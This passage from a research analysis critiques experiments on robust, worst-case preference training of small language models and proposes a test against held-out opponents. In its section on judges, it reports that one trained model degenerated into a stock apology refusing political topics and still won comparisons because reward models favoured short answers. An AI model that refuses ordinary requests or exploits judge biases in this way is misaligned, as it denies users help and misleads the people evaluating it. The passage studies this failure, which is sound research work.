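Horwitz and colleagues describe their result as "robustness without a performance tax". The comparison with the risk-neutral model that used one sample supports this. On random prompts, the win rate on the worst quarter of prompts rose by 6.6 points, and its ratio to the average win rate rose from 55.6% to 61.9%. If the average had stayed the same, that change in the ratio could have raised the win rate on the worst quarter by at most 6.3 points, so the average must have risen too.

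For random prompts, the paper gives inconsistent results on how the entropic and CVaR models compare with the risk-neutral models that used eight samples. The main text reports that the entropic and CVaR models matched or exceeded the risk-neutral model against every opponent on preference, safety and the combined measure, which would make their averages at least as high. But the appendix reports that the highest averages for safety and the combined measure belong to the risk-neutral models with eight samples and to a model called gDRO.

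Despite its name, the competing gDRO model has no adversary. It gives more severe prompts a larger fixed weight in the average. This fixed weighting was among the best on average, so any benefit of worst-case training has to be measured against a sensible weighted average as well as a plain one.

The ratio of tail to average can also be misleading. A model with an average of 75% and a tail of 45% has a ratio of 60%, while a model with an average of 60% and a tail of 42% has a ratio of 70% despite being worse on both measures. The appendix uses this ratio to rank the models with eight samples, so a higher ratio could partly reflect a lower average. Any loss in average performance from caution was probably small in this experiment, but the published results do not rule one out.

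### Judges, model sizes and opponents

Automated judges are a particular problem for worst-case training. In the experiment by Pásztor and colleagues, the RLOO model ended up repeating the same apology, saying it could not discuss political topics. It still beat the base model 59% of the time. Two of the five reward models favour short and simple answers, and the refusal won 89% of comparisons on complexity and 85% on verbosity, but only 32% on helpfulness.

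An adversary that searches for the strongest opponent will find such flaws. The Leader won 73% of the time against the base model and 61% against the RLOO model, so by this judge's standards the RLOO model's refusal is the harder opponent. A method that shifts weight towards harder opponents would train more on beating that refusal. Training to maximize the average win rate would also be affected, but the refusal's weight would not grow.

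Using the same judge for training and evaluation hides this problem. Pásztor and colleagues used the same judge for both in their small experiment, and Horwitz and colleagues did so for preference but not for safety.

The models were also small, with at most 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026. Larger models might produce answers closer in quality, which would make taste more important and cycles along with it. But more capable judges might be more consistent and produce fewer cycles. The experiments cannot show which effect is stronger.

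Horwitz and colleagues used only eight opponents, and five of them were the same model at different temperatures, so that model makes up five eighths of the pooled result. At the two highest temperatures, every policy won on nearly every prompt, so those opponents provide almost no evidence about robustness.

None of the eight opponents had been trained to beat the policies they faced. In the experiment with the Follower, it was the only evaluation opponent with such training, and every other model had its lowest win rate against it. Part of the Follower's advantage comes from revising a draft, but a policy's worst win rate against a pool of released models may still be much higher than its win rate against one opponent trained to beat it.

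### A test with held-out opponents

A direct test would train models for different objectives and compare them against opponents that none of them faced in training. It could use eight models from four developers as training opponents and four models from two other developers for evaluation. Holding out whole developers matters because models from the same developer often share weaknesses.

Before training a maximin policy, it is useful to train one policy against each of the eight training opponents and measure all 64 win rates. If one policy does best against every opponent, the choice of objective hardly matters for these prompts, and there is little reason to continue. If different policies do best against different opponents, solving the 8×8 game defined by these win rates gives the mixture of the eight policies with the highest worst-case win rate. Comparing that rate with the worst-case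 win rate of the best single policy shows how much there is to gain.

The main experiment would then train four policies from the same starting model:

1. The fixed-opponent policy trains against one of the eight, chosen in advance.
2. The average policy trains against all eight with equal weights.
3. The maximin policy trains against the same eight, using multiplicative weights.
4. The self-play policy trains against itself and uses no list of opponents.

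All four should use the same prompts, KL penalty, number of opposing samples and number of judgments. Otherwise a difference in sample counts could look like an effect of caution. The evaluation should include the last model and a mixture of saved models for every method. Each method needs several training runs, since two runs with the same objective can differ.

An evaluator should report the mean and lowest win rates over the four held-out opponents and over the training opponents. Detecting a difference of 3 percentage points between two policies against one opponent, with 80% power at the 5% significance level, takes about 4,400 comparisons per policy. Four policies and four held-out opponents therefore require about 70,000 judgments for each set of training runs. With this many comparisons, sampling error lowers the measured minimum by less than one percentage point. The main judge should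 be one that no policy trained with, and human raters should check a sample of its decisions, including pairs of answers of similar length.

Suppose the average policy wins 60% of the time on average against the held-out opponents and 45% against the hardest one. If the maximin policy scores 58% and 52%, it loses two percentage points on average and gains seven in the worst case. If its minimum is higher only against the eight training opponents, it has learned to handle those eight but not opponents in general. Training an extra adversary against each finished policy, with the same amount of compute for each, would test whether a good result on the held-out models holds up under a deliberate search for weaknesses.
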